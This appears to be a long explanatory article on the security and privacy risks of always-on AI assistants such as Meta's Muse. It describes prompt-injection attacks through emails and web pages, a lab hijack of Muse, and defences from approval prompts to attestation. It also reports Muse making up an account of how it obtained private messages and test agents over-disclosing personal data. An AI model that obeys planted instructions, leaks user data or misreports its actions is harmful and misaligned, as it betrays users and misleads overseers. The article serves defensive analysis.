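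Experienced users of Claude Code let it proceed without asking for approval about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted it more often. They apparently watched the work and stepped in when it went wrong. This may well be a better use of their attention than approving every step, but it requires someone to be watching, and the user of an always-on assistant is often asleep or at work.

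ChatGPT can start a task when a new Gmail message arrives, and the task pauses if an action needs approval. A user might wake up to a dozen requests that built up overnight, some caused by strangers' emails. The pause keeps the assistant from acting alone, but the user then reviews the requests in a batch, without having seen what led to them.

Microsoft argues that "the safer platform isn't the one with the most approval gates". It recommends placing controls where the agent can't reach them, since an agent may be able to get around any control inside its own environment. Sentinel and the mail provider's scopes both follow this principle. But if such a control repeatedly asks a tired person for approval, it still depends on that person's answer.

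### What one approval goes on to permit

The prompts in an assistant look fairly similar, but some approvals cover one action and others remain in force for months.

| Approval | What it permits | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Send this email | One email | When the email goes out |
| Make this trade, in a ChatGPT finance plugin | One transaction | When the transaction is complete |
| Open this site in the cloud browser | Visits to the site, though important actions need separate confirmation | When the user changes the setting, if the permission is a lasting one |
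| Sign in to this site | Use of the account in later tasks | When the session expires or the user clears the site's data |
| Connect this app | Everything within the permissions granted | When the user disconnects the app |
| "Allow all actions" | Supported actions in the app, possibly without further confirmation | When the user changes the setting |

The sign-in is probably the easiest to misjudge. After a login, a website gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the browser on later visits so that the user doesn't have to enter the password again. A dot's browser keeps these cookies until they expire, which could take minutes or months depending on the site.

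Suppose Petra lets her dot sign in to a shop on Monday to track a parcel. On Thursday, an attacker's email tricks the dot into returning to the shop. The dot is still signed in, so Petra isn't asked to approve a new login, and the attacker doesn't need her password.

The dot should still ask before it buys anything, and Petra would have to make any password change herself. But OpenAI says these confirmations cover actions that are hard to reverse or that create a commitment, such as a payment. Looking up her home address and past orders fits neither description, so the dot may well do it without asking.

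Petra can end the session by clearing the shop's cookies in the cloud browser's settings. If she did this after each task, she would have to approve every login again, which would bring back the problem of repetition. A reasonable compromise is to clear only the sessions that could do the most damage. Xcelcor suggests starting with a site where a mistake would do little harm and leaving the bank for later.

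A user's approval of a tool can also remain in effect after the tool changes. Anthropic warns that a tool running on someone else's server can change its behavior at any time. A tool installed on the user's own machine is easier to keep on one version, which an expert can inspect.

### The NebuSec finding

In NebuSec's laboratory test of Muse, mentioned earlier, researchers stole conversations and memories after Muse opened a malicious web page, and the user saw no approval prompt, according to The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026). The researchers could also alter the memories.

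Credential separation could not have protected this data, because an assistant has to read its memories to use them. Separation works for passwords because other software can enter them without showing them to the assistant. Altering memories may be a more lasting danger than exposing them.

NebuSec then took over the user's virtual machine, which gave it control of both Sentinel and the credential store. Approval prompts would do little to stop an attacker in that position, because the attacker would control the program that issues them. Only the scopes at the mail provider would still limit the attacker's access.

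The breach stopped at that one machine, so an attacker would have had to repeat the work for each victim. This is evidence for giving every user a separate machine, but an attacker may still be able to break out of one. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, just before the launch, Meta fixed a flaw that could have let a Muse user reach internal company databases.

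NebuSec says that each of Muse's controls worked as designed and that the attack still succeeded. This is a little hard to reconcile with a list of flaws that needed fixing. NebuSec most likely means that each part did what its developers intended, but the researchers exploited gaps the design had not covered.

Meta has not publicly confirmed the fixes that NebuSec reported, and NebuSec did not say whether anyone had reached user data before the fixes were made. After a real breach of this kind, disconnecting an app in Muse might not be enough. The user would also have to withdraw Muse's access at the mail provider and change every stored password, because an attacker might have kept copies of the credentials.

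### The September flaw on Macs

An attacker who is already on the user's computer can compromise an assistant without breaking into the cloud. On September 21, the security researcher Patrick Wardle published a flaw in Muse's Mac app. The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026) explains that only malware already running under the user's account could exploit it. Such malware could read what the user dictated to Muse, add its own instructions and steal the token for the user's Muse account.

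Muse made malware on a computer more dangerous. macOS normally restricts an app's access to the camera and to other apps' files and saved logins, so malware has to overcome each restriction separately. Muse's users have already given it much of this access, and anyone who controls Muse can use all of it. Security software may not notice, because the commands come from a legitimate app.

Wardle also used the stolen token beyond the Mac, to read the account's chat history and have the Muse app on his own iPhone report the phone's exact location. He found no weakness in Meta's cloud system, and macOS continued to protect other apps' saved passwords. In his tests, Muse drafted messages but did not send any on its own. Columbus (2026) reports in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that Meta fixed the app within a day.

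The permissions on the computer itself therefore deserve as much care as the connectors. A dispute from the same month shows how hard it can be to know what they allow. A columnist for the magazine Inc. wrote that Muse had read private messages without permission, and Meta denied it. The developer Manton Reece tried to reproduce the access with test code in his own Mac app. macOS blocked the app from opening the database of Apple's Messages app because the user had not granted Full Disk Access, which covers nearly all files. When he tried to go through another app, macOS showed a prompt that the columnist would surely have noticed.

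Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, concludes that Muse probably does not read that database without permission, but that nobody can now establish what happened. Muse's own account was no help, because it had made up its first explanation of how it got the messages. The test also covers only one way of getting the text. In the Reuters test with Signal, Muse instead used screenshots and accessibility tools, which refusing Full Disk Access would not have prevented. To keep messages from the assistant, a user also has to refuse it permission to record the screen and use the accessibility tools.

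## Giving the assistant only chosen or public material

Refusing a permission closes one route to a user's data. A user can also start with an assistant that has no data and add only the material a task needs. An attacker can't use the assistant to steal material it was never given, whether by sending it a cleverly worded email or by taking over the whole machine, as NebuSec did with Muse.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), which proposes a way to program agents with labeled data, separates two questions that the common term "public material" merges: who may observe a piece of data, and what sources influenced it. For Petra, this means asking whether a leak would do harm and whether a stranger could have written the text.

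| Material | Would a leak hurt? | Could a stranger have written it? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price list on Petra's own website | No | No | Little beyond the model's own mistakes |
| A web page, review or comment | No | Yes | Planted instructions or false claims |
| Her passport scan and tax return | Yes | No | Text from elsewhere may lead the assistant to leak them |
| Her inbox and call notes | Yes | Yes | The instructions and the data to steal arrive together |

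Someone has to choose the public pages too, because a page that is harmless to leak may still contain instructions meant to manipulate the assistant. Either a hostile web page or a passport scan is fairly safe for an assistant to read on its own. An assistant that reads both has two of the three parts of the lethal trifecta, untrusted content and private data, and lacks only the third, a way to send data out.

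The second question is one of degree, because strangers write published papers too. Anyone can post a comment containing instructions in a minute, but getting instructions into a particular journal article takes months, and the editors have to miss them. The text also has to stay the same after it is chosen. If Petra gives her assistant links, the site owners can change the pages after she has checked them, but they can't change a copy she has saved.

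### Two sets of rules from military computing

In 1973 David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula described a model for US military computers that held documents of different secrecy. The Bell–LaPadula model has two main rules:

- No reading up: a person or program may not read material above its own secrecy level.
- No writing down: it may not write to a place below its own secrecy level.

The second rule protects against a program, such as a misled assistant, that has permission to read a secret file and then copies it into a public one, whether by mistake or because someone tampered with the program.

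Kenneth Biba reversed the rules a few years later to protect integrity, meaning how far people can rely on data:

- No reading down: a program may not read material less trustworthy than its own level.
- No writing up: it may not write to a place more trustworthy than its own level.

Under Biba's strict rules, a trusted assistant could not read a stranger's email. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies a milder version of these rules to agents. The agent may read the email, but doing so lowers its integrity level, and it may no longer authorize important actions.

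We can combine the two models with two labels. Let secrecy *s* be 1 for private material and 0 for public material. Let trust *t* be 1 for text that Petra wrote or chose and 0 for text that anyone could have written. An assistant that has read *n* items takes on the highest secrecy and the lowest trust among them:

*s* = max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) and *t* = min(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ)

It may then write to a destination with secrecy *S* and trust *T* only if *S* ≥ *s* and *T* ≤ *t*. The table applies this rule to four destinations. Outsiders can see a web address that the assistant opens, and nobody relies on it (*S* = 0, *T* = 0). A briefing is private, and Petra can judge it for herself (1, 0). Long-term memory is private, but later sessions rely on it (1, 1). An email in Petra's name leaves her account, and the client relies on it (0, 1).

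| The assistant has read | Open a web address | Brief Petra | Save to memory | Email a client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen public material | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any public web page | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Petra's own private files | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Her inbox | No | Yes | No | No |

Under these rules, an assistant that has read Petra's inbox may only brief her, while one that has read only chosen public material may do everything. The rules are too strict for most users because they stop a mail assistant from answering mail. Bell and LaPadula allowed exceptions for "trusted subjects", which may write information to a lower security level. Petra acts as a trusted subject when she reads a draft and sends it herself. CaMeL and FIDES relax the rules by labeling individual values instead of the whole assistant.

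Labels of this kind also tend to become more restrictive over time. In an early scheme, if someone opened a public dictionary while working on a secret report, the dictionary became secret too, and everything gradually moved towards the top level. An always-on assistant would probably be labelled both private and untrusted after one morning of use. Starting a new session for each job, without shared memory, resets the labels.

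### One assistant with and without the inbox

Suppose Petra translates medical texts and wants an assistant to help her follow the field. She gives it saved copies of 200 published papers, transcripts of conference talks and a public calendar of medical conferences. The assistant has no connectors and no notes about her. A second version has the same material plus her full inbox and permission to send mail.

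Now suppose that an attack succeeds completely against each version, and that both have a way to send data out.

| What the attack yields | Chosen public material | The same material and the full inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The questions Petra has asked | Her questions, ten years of mail, and sign-in codes as they arrive |
| Further accounts | None | Call notes, document folder, shop, mobile carrier, payment service, bank |
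| Other people's data | Only what they have published | Clients' documents, and messages from everyone who has written to her |
| Actions in her name | None | Emails to clients, deleted messages |
| False answers | A wrong medical term, an invented conference | The same, plus false prices and bank account numbers |
| Repair | Delete the assistant and load the papers again | Change passwords, check every account, warn clients |

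The first version can't open any of the six further accounts in the account graph from the earlier example, because none of its material contains a reset link or a password.

Both versions can summarize new papers, compare how authors use a term and list conferences on a subject. For these tasks, access to the inbox adds a great deal of risk and almost no benefit. The first version can't answer a client, find out what Petra charged last year or chase an unpaid invoice. It can do only part of some other tasks. For example, it can find three conferences in May, but Petra has to check whether she is free.

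### Withholding is stronger than forbidding

Petra might instead connect the inbox and tell the assistant to use it only when a task requires it. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of arrangement with agents that filled in web forms for a job application, a product return, a trip and a medical appointment. Each agent received a summary with everything the form required except one fact. It could also access more sensitive material that the user had not offered, such as account pages and insurance documents. The forms included friendly text suggesting that extra details would help, but no hidden instructions.

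Many agents searched for the missing fact and then put other information they found into the optional fields. In completed forms, agents disclosed 36.2% of the personal information they should have withheld, on a score that combines its amount and sensitivity. They also disclosed 38.6% of the available details about other people, such as relatives and travel companions. In the job application, some models invented an email address instead of searching for one.

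Written rules helped only partly. When the instructions listed the permitted sources and fields, the share of attempts that succeeded without improper disclosure rose from 10.3% to 23.3%. But the agents completed only 29.8% of the tasks. (The paper gives both 41.1% and 52.8% as the completion rate without the rules.)

When agents had a complete summary and an ordinary form, they completed 83.3% of the tasks and never disclosed too much. Good preparation therefore helps a lot, but a hostile site owner can always add a field the user did not expect.

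Cheong and colleagues also had a second model check each form before the agent submitted it and clear any optional field whose content did not come from the summary. In a smaller test, this cut the disclosure score from 32.4% to 1.2% without reducing the number of completed tasks. But the agent had still read the sensitive pages, so an attacker with another way to extract data might still have obtained their contents.

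*AirGapAgent* (2024) gives the part of the system that talks to outsiders only the data relevant to the user's task. It selects that data based only on the user's request, before any outsider can influence the choice. For a restaurant booking, that part might receive a name, a time and the number of guests. If the restaurant then asks for a medical history, the system can't reveal it because the part that replies never received it.

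### Dividing the mail

Petra can avoid giving one assistant her full inbox, without withholding her mail altogether, by using two assistants that don't share data with each other. The first reads her mail but has no browser and can't send anything. The second searches the web but has no information about her. If she copies a hotel address from the second to the first, a planted instruction may come with it, but the first has no way to send data out. Copying a client's letter to the second is dangerous because that assistant has web access and could leak the contents.

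The separation fails if both assistants use the same long-term memory. It is also less convenient. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) contains 184 test tasks based on requests from people who use OpenClaw, and 68% of the tasks need more than one application. One assistant could handle many of those combinations, such as mail and calendar, but a task like booking a trip around existing appointments would probably need both assistants.

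Limiting what an assistant can access can prevent accidental disclosures as well as attacks. In an example from *PrivacyBench* (2025), a user tells a colleague in a private chat about plans to resign. Later the user asks an assistant to draft an email to a manager about future goals, and the assistant mentions the planned resignation in the draft. An assistant with access only to work email would not have seen the chat.

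Petra can also forward individual messages to a separate mailbox for the assistant. No shop or bank has the new address, so password-reset links don't arrive there. A forwarded message can still carry hidden instructions, but an attacker then gets only the other messages she has forwarded, and she can empty the mailbox after each job. The mailbox should accept mail only from her own address and check that the sender is genuine. Otherwise anyone who learns the address can write to the assistant directly.

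Petra could also have software pass the assistant only mail from approved senders. If she leaves automated senders off the list, this keeps out most password-reset links too. Like a closed list of recipients, the list excludes new clients until she adds them and still includes approved accounts that have been hijacked. A message from Bob may also quote text by Carl, who isn't on the list.

A similar limit can apply to recipients. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes a mail connector the company made, which records where it first found each address. The assistant may write to an address from a message's "From", "To", "Cc" or "Reply-To" line, but not to one that appeared only in the text or an attachment. The user can add exceptions in a settings file that the assistant can't access.

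This rule stops the assistant from obeying an email that asks it to send all invoices to a different address given in the text. But the rule still allows a reply to the attacker, whose own address is in the "From" line. The connector also has a mode that prevents such replies by leaving out all five tools for sending mail, though the assistant can still file and draft it.

### Limiting the time window

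An assistant that can read only the last two weeks of mail can't reveal a lease from 2019. This limit protects older mail but does little to protect Petra's other accounts, because the password reset links that still work are in the newest messages.

If the software holds back each message for a day, most reset links and sign-in codes will have expired before the assistant sees them. Combining this delay with a two-week window would therefore protect both the archive and the live codes. However, the assistant couldn't help with anything urgent, and a hostile email would still reach it a day later.

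Users can also limit how long the connection lasts. Sullivan advises people trying out many agents not to give any of them permanent access to email, according to The News International. Petra could connect her mailbox for an afternoon to sort her invoices, then disconnect it in the evening. She would also have to check what the assistant had saved to memory.

### Redaction before reading

Software can remove sensitive details from an email before the model reads it, so this protection doesn't depend on the model's judgment. That judgment failed in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, when Jarvis returned an unredacted email.

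*Who Asked for My Data?* (2026), a paper on agents that operate phone apps, recommends filtering the screen on the device so that the agent sees only what the task needs. It also says that permission to view data should not imply permission to disclose it.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MINIM*, built and tested a filter of this kind. It runs on the user's own device and gives every element of a page two scores from 0 to 10, one for how sensitive it is and one for how necessary it is for the current task. It then applies three rules:

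1. If necessity is below 1, remove the element.
2. If necessity is at least 1 and sensitivity is at least 5, replace the sensitive content with a placeholder.
3. Keep everything else.

For example, when a user wants to answer an email, the filter keeps the message but hides a sign-in code shown in a notification beside it. In 662 test cases based on shopping, Reddit and Gmail pages, it kept 94.9% of the elements the task needed. It exposed only 10.1% of the sensitive content on the full page that the task didn't need, and hid more than 99.9% of the codes, passwords and notifications that the researchers inserted.

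These results are good, but they measure which elements remained, not whether an agent then completed the task. Yu and colleagues were concerned about a model provider collecting too much data, and they did not test prompt injection. An attacker could try to write an email that makes a code look necessary.

In Petra's example, removing reset messages, links and codes cut the number of further accounts from six to two. These are relatively easy to redact because they have a recognizable form. Deciding what a task needs is harder. If the request is "deal with my new mail", almost anything in the inbox could be necessary. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists this decision among the open problems of data minimization, the principle of using only necessary data.

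Users may be able to withhold much of their personal information without getting less useful answers. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, took chat messages containing personal details and looked for the most heavily redacted version of each that still produced an equally useful answer. They could delete 85.7% of the details and make another 8.6% vaguer with GPT-5, but could delete only 19.3% with the smallest model they tested.

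The search by Zhou and colleagues is useful for measurement but not as a practical filter. It compares each answer with the answer to the full message, so the model must be given the full message. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to decide directly what to remove, the models mostly kept too much. For example, they often replaced "New York" with "a city in the US" when they could have deleted it.

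A filter on the user's device also has to be a small model. *POLAR-Bench* (2026) had models talk to an outsider who tried to draw out protected details. The leading models withheld more than 99% of these details, while the weakest small model revealed over half. Special training may make up for small size. MINIM's specially trained filter let through about half as much sensitive material as the best of seven general models that Yu and colleagues tried in its place.

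### Checking what the assistant sends

Data minimization can also apply to outgoing messages. In *AgentPrivArena*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave agents 389 tasks, none involving an attacker, on working mail, chat, calendar and other services filled with invented data. They counted a leak if at least two of three AI judges found that the agent's final action revealed a protected fact. The table gives averages across five models.

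| Safeguard | Tasks with a leak | Helpfulness (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 2.60 |
| A general instruction to respect privacy | 43.0% | 2.64 |
| A check for facts that identify other people | 26.5% | 2.55 |
| A check for facts the task does not need | 19.7% | 2.59 |
| A check of whether the fact suits the recipient and purpose | 17.8% | 2.59 |

The instruction had little effect, as in the GapLeak tests. The check for unnecessary facts cut leaks by more than half with almost no loss of helpfulness, which suggests that many of the leaked facts weren't needed for the task. But something still leaked in about one task in five. The check also inspects only what the agent writes, so it reduces careless disclosure but the agent can still reach every record.

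### Deleting old mail and recordings

According to *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, the principle behind data-protection law is to collect, keep and disclose no more than a stated purpose requires. Most advice about assistants concerns disclosure, but keeping less protects against more kinds of attacker. If Petra deletes the email with her passport scan, her assistant can't disclose it from her mailbox, and a thief who steals her laptop or breaks into her mail provider can't find it there.

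Call recordings are good candidates for deletion, because Petra rarely needs the audio once she has corrected the notes of a call. If she must keep some records for tax or legal reasons, she can move them to a drive that no assistant can read.

Deleting emails does not remove every copy. The people the user wrote to have their own, the provider may keep backups for a while, and the assistant may have saved the important parts to memory. Deletion works best before the user connects the mailbox, because no assistant has read the emails yet.

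### What public material still gives away

Petra's assistant has access only to public material, but it still receives her questions. If she repeatedly asks about trials of one rare cancer drug, the searches may reveal a client's unannounced product or suggest that she is ill. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured how much searches can reveal when an agent also has private documents. Agents answered chains of questions that alternated between company files and the web, while another model tried to work out what was in the files from the web searches alone.

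With a small open model, the observer learned at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of runs. For example, if one search was about a shop's growth in online traffic and a later one included "15%", the observer could infer the figure. Training the agent only to answer better raised the rate to 51.8%, partly because the agent searched more. Training that also penalized leaks lowered the rate to 6.5%. Also removing all names from the searches lowered it to 1.1%, but the agent then completed 52.6% of the chains instead of 58.1%.

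These rates assume an observer who sees every search in order, so a single website would usually learn less. Petra's assistant has no private files to leak in this way, and she can hide most of her questions from websites too. If her software downloads the same journals every week regardless of what she plans to ask, its requests reveal nothing about any particular question, a property computer scientists call noninterference. The company that runs the model still sees her questions, unless she uses a model on her own computer.

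Public facts that are harmless separately can also expose a person when combined. A professional directory may list Petra's business address, and a conference program may list her as a speaker in Lisbon on a certain day. If she works from home, the two together show where she lives and when her home is likely to be empty. Anyone could combine them by hand, but an assistant makes it quicker. Keeping her inbox private doesn't help, because both facts are public. She can limit her own assistant to sources about subjects rather than people, but that doesn't restrict anyone else's assistant.

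False answers may be the most serious remaining risk. If a planted passage makes the assistant give the wrong unit for a dose, Petra could copy the error into a patient leaflet, which might do more harm than a leaked email. Secrecy rules don't prevent this. Choosing the sources makes planted text less likely, but the chosen papers can still contain errors. A small, fixed collection makes answers easier to check, because the assistant can quote the passage it used and Petra can open the same saved copy.

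### Tasks that need private data

The strongest objection to giving an assistant only public material is that most of what people want from it depends on private data. The tasks by Jang and colleagues, for example, include sending a friend money after checking her contact details, comparing the cost of two booked trips with a credit card balance, and working out how much the user usually tips for food deliveries. An assistant with only public material could do almost none of these tasks.

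These tasks were designed to test personal assistance, so they don't show what share of all requests needs private data. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, fully completed 55.4% of the tasks. Newer models probably do better, so users who withhold their private data give up more help.

Choosing material can still help with some private tasks, because they may need only a few documents rather than a connection to the whole account. Another of the tasks is to rank the people the user sent money to over the last two complete months. The user could download two bank statements and give the assistant only those. Petra could do the same for her yearly accounts with a folder of invoices. This doesn't work for answering the overnight mail, because she can't choose messages that haven't arrived yet.

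## Transparency and outside scrutiny

Anyone who lets an assistant read a whole mailbox relies on software they can't inspect, run by a company they have to trust. Openness can reduce that dependence in three ways.

| Form of openness | Example | How it could limit harm | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity records | Muse's log of what it has done | The user notices an attack sooner and repairs the damage | The user |
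| Publication | Design papers, test results, incident reports | Outsiders find flaws, and users connect fewer accounts or choose another product | Researchers, journalists and the company |
| Verifiable systems | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | A phone refuses to send data to a server that runs unknown software | The phone, and researchers who examine the software |

### Activity records

A record of the assistant's actions can't prevent an attack, but it can limit how long the damage lasts. In the earlier example, a fraudulent email made an assistant save a false bank account number, and the user paid the supplier three weeks later. A user who read the record every week would have had about three chances to catch the change before paying.

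A record of the assistant's actions has to be specific to be useful. A reader would learn nothing from "Updated memory", but the old line, the new line and the email the assistant had just read would probably be enough. In the Gemini calendar case, "created an event" would have looked harmless unless the entry mentioned that outsiders could read the event.

The software around the model has to write the record, because a model may invent an explanation of what it did, as Muse did in the Inc. columnist's case. The agent should also be unable to change old entries. One method is to give each entry *eᵢ* a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

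*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ*₋₁, *eᵢ*)

If an attacker rewrites entry 40 in the log, its fingerprint and every later one change. A phone that has stored the latest fingerprint can recompute the chain and detect the change. An attacker who takes over the whole machine, as NebuSec did, could still write false entries from then on but couldn't secretly change the entries showing how the attack began.

The bigger weakness is that few users are likely to read such a record. Claude Code users paid less and less attention even to prompts that interrupted their work, and a log is easier to ignore because it doesn't interrupt them. Software could shorten the log to the changes an attacker is most likely to need, such as a new recipient, an unfamiliar website or an edited memory. Petra might read five lines every evening, but the short version would leave out an attack that used a familiar recipient.

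A detailed record is also another private file to protect. Deleting it after a month would limit what a thief could learn, but it would also destroy the evidence of a false memory that the user discovers in the sixth week.

### Muse's bug bounty

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws to a company privately. Meta limited its bounty for Muse to some researchers before the launch, then opened it to everyone on September 8. Sheasha reports a maximum payment of $300,000, with a limit of $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user. Koebler reports that Meta reserves the highest payment for an escape from a user's virtual machine.

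These sums suggest that Meta takes prompt injection seriously, but a maximum payment doesn't show how many reports Meta received or how many were valid. Bounty reports also go to the company, which can fix a flaw and pay the researcher without telling users.

Meta published Muse's design in some detail on the day of the launch. The description helps an expert judge which parts matter most, but it doesn't show how well they work. Published success rates, where they exist, rarely cover a personal mailbox.

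### Three disclosures in four weeks

The first disclosure came on September 25, when the news site The Information reported that an outside researcher had found a flaw through the bounty program. According to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), an attacker could have used the flaw to get into a user's virtual machine and reach sensitive personal information, and Meta first rated it SEV-2, its third-highest severity level. The details came from internal incident reports, according to The News International's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (2026).

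Muse had been public for 17 days when the news came out, so ordinary users can't have been exposed for longer than that beforehand. Meta had not disclosed the flaw, and people who connected their mail during those days did so without knowing about it.

Meta responded by adding a clearer safety warning to Muse. A warning may persuade people to connect fewer accounts, but careful use can't fix a vulnerability in a virtual machine. The warning also came too late for people who had already connected all their accounts.

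On October 5, Koebler reported on the escape flaws that Meta had fixed just before the launch. Meta's own engineers had found them. Several were in the Linux software that runs the virtual machines, and at least one was related to a flaw that had become public in July after 16 years in the Linux code. The problem was serious enough to reach Mark Zuckerberg, and security teams worked nights and weekends on it.

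Meta may not have fixed all of these flaws before it launched Muse, in which case they could have put the public at risk. According to an internal post from September 18, the work began on August 27, only 12 days before the launch, and took a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of it probably continued after Muse came out. The work included limiting which network addresses Muse's machines could contact and which parts of Meta's systems they could reach.

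The public learned about these flaws from a leak almost four weeks after launch. An anonymous Meta source told Koebler the company had rushed out "half-baked protections" and that many senior engineers thought a massive breach was inevitable. This is one person's account of what colleagues believe, so it is weaker evidence than the internal post. Koebler notes that a security push before a major launch is not necessarily unusual.

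### The shared conversations

The third disclosure concerned a feature that let Muse users share a conversation through a link. The security company Claroc reported the problem to Meta on October 8 and made it public on October 18. Meta suspended the feature on October 20.

Each link contained the conversation's title and a random identifier, which Claroc considered long enough to resist guessing. Muse put both in the hostname, the part of a web address that names the site. When someone opens a link, their browser looks up the hostname in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of sites. Some companies collect these lookups in searchable archives, mainly to help investigators trace attacks and phishing, so opening a link once could be enough to archive it. If Muse had put the title and identifier after the hostname, the lookup would not have contained them.

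Claroc searched one commercial archive and found more than 6,800 hostnames of shared conversations, according to TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026). The researchers had expected this to take real effort, but "it took one query", they said (Wilkins, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information*, 2026).

The researchers opened only a few hundred of the pages, and most were unremarkable. The others included a loan application, a company's revenue review, and notes for a confidential call with a recruiter, including the time and a contact's name. KIberblick's *Meta Muse* (2026), a report on a German technology site, also mentions a to-do list with a bank's fraud warning and part of an account number. Claroc did not ask the people involved whether they had meant these pages to be public.

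Anyone who shared a conversation on the day of the launch could have been exposed for six weeks. Claroc found no evidence of misuse, but it could not rule out that someone else had found the links. On the day Meta suspended the feature, 40 links that had previously worked no longer opened. The titles remain in the archives, however, and some are revealing on their own.

Meta had reason to expect trouble with shared links. More than a year earlier, Fortune (2025) reported that shared conversations from several companies' chatbots, including Meta's, had turned up in search engines. More than 10,000 people had also signed a petition about accidental sharing in Meta's AI app (Mozilla Foundation, *Meta*, 2025). The technical cause was different in Muse, but the earlier cases had already shown that people treat share links as private when they aren't.

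### Does scrutiny reduce harm?

Scrutiny clearly led to repairs in these cases. It is harder to show that scrutiny prevented harm, because none of the cases has a known victim and nobody knows what would have happened without it.

The escape flaws are the best example of scrutiny that came early enough. Meta's engineers did most of that work privately, though public research on Linux may have helped them. In the other two cases, outsiders found the problem after people had started using the product. This is partly unavoidable, because most outside researchers can't test a product before its release. The private bounty was meant to let some of them do so, but it evidently missed some problems.

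The timing of the sharing case suggests that publicity can matter more than a private report. Meta left the feature on for ten days after Claroc's report and for two more after Claroc published. It announced the suspension when journalists asked about it. Meta may already have been working on a fix, but until the link stopped working, that work did not protect a user whose loan application was online.

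Scrutiny can also add to the danger. During those last two days, the links still worked after Claroc had explained the method, so anyone who read the post and had access to such an archive could have repeated the search. Researchers often give a company a deadline, commonly 90 days, before they publish. If Claroc had waited longer, fewer people would have known the method, but the pages would have stayed open to anyone who had already discovered it.

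Companies can also repair a cloud service without telling anyone. Users don't have to install anything, but they still need a public advisory so they know whether to change passwords or check the assistant's memory for false entries. After the NebuSec test, Muse's users had only the researchers' word that the flaws were gone.

As with published test failures, a long list of disclosed flaws may only show that many people looked.

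### Kerckhoffs's principle

The usual objection to publishing a design is that attackers will read it too. Anyone who reads Sheasha's post learns that Sentinel checks outgoing requests and that the credentials are outside the agent's container, and so learns what to attack.

The standard argument against relying on a secret design dates from 1883, when the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out requirements for military ciphers. He argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained its design. Only the key has to stay secret, because an army can change a key in minutes but can't easily replace all its equipment.

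The principle applies well to the parts of an assistant that follow fixed rules. If a mail provider grants the assistant read-only permission, an attacker who knows this still can't use that permission to send mail. Secrecy also wouldn't last long for a mass-market product, because attackers can test it on their own accounts.

Muse's share links failed because the design copied the random identifier, which was supposed to be secret, to a place where others could read it. As Claroc put it, "a hostname is not a secret". Keeping the design secret would have helped very little, since anyone who received a link could see how Muse had built it.

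The principle applies less well to language models and classifiers, which have no key. An attacker who learns exactly how a classifier responds can keep rewording an email until it gets through, and the company can't fix this by changing a password. The attacker in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment had this kind of inside knowledge. Keeping such details private may therefore delay attackers, but the company shouldn't depend on it.

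Kerckhoffs also didn't claim that publishing a design makes it secure. Someone competent has to examine it and report what they find. The Linux flaw remained in public code for 16 years, even though many companies depend on the software.

### How a phone can check a server

Users also can't tell from a published design whether the company runs it. Remote attestation addresses this by letting a device verify which software a server is running before sending it any data.

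Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, is the best-known consumer example. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. In simplified form, a request goes through these steps:

1. The server's security chip holds a private signing key that never leaves the chip. Apple has certified the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the chip computes a measurement *m* = H(software), a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
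3. The chip signs a statement that contains *m* and a public encryption key *k*. Only this server can decrypt what someone encrypts with *k*.
4. The phone checks the signature and looks for *m* in a public log *L* of approved software.
5. If the signature is valid and *m* ∈ *L*, the phone encrypts the request with *k* and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The log has to be public because, if Apple could show each phone a different one, it could approve a version of the software that spies on one person without anyone else noticing. Apple can add entries to the log but can't remove them unnoticed, and it publishes the software behind each entry so that researchers can examine it. It offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws.

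Meta uses attestation in WhatsApp, where a system called Private Processing runs AI features such as message summaries. According to Meta (2025), the user's device compares the server's measurements with a ledger kept by a third party before it sends anything. Meta also publishes a technical guide, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), last updated on October 20, 2026.

Outside audits of WhatsApp's Private Inference are some of the best evidence for having outsiders examine a system before users are exposed to its flaws. NCC Group (2025) spent 115 person-days on its review. Trail of Bits, a second security company, found that an attacker could steal one server's signed statement and present it from a fake server anywhere in the world (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). WhatsApp users would then have sent their messages to the attacker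 while their phones reported that everything was in order.

Meta fixed this by having every statement include a random number that the phone picks for that connection, so an old statement no longer matches. Before launch, it fully resolved 16 of the auditors' findings and partly resolved four. Trail of Bits rates the remaining eight as low-severity or informational.

Attestation identifies the software a server is running but doesn't show that it is safe. A program with a serious flaw can still pass. The hardware that attestation relies on can also be compromised. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the server, which most criminals don't have, but the company that owns the building does.

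### Muse's Confidential VM

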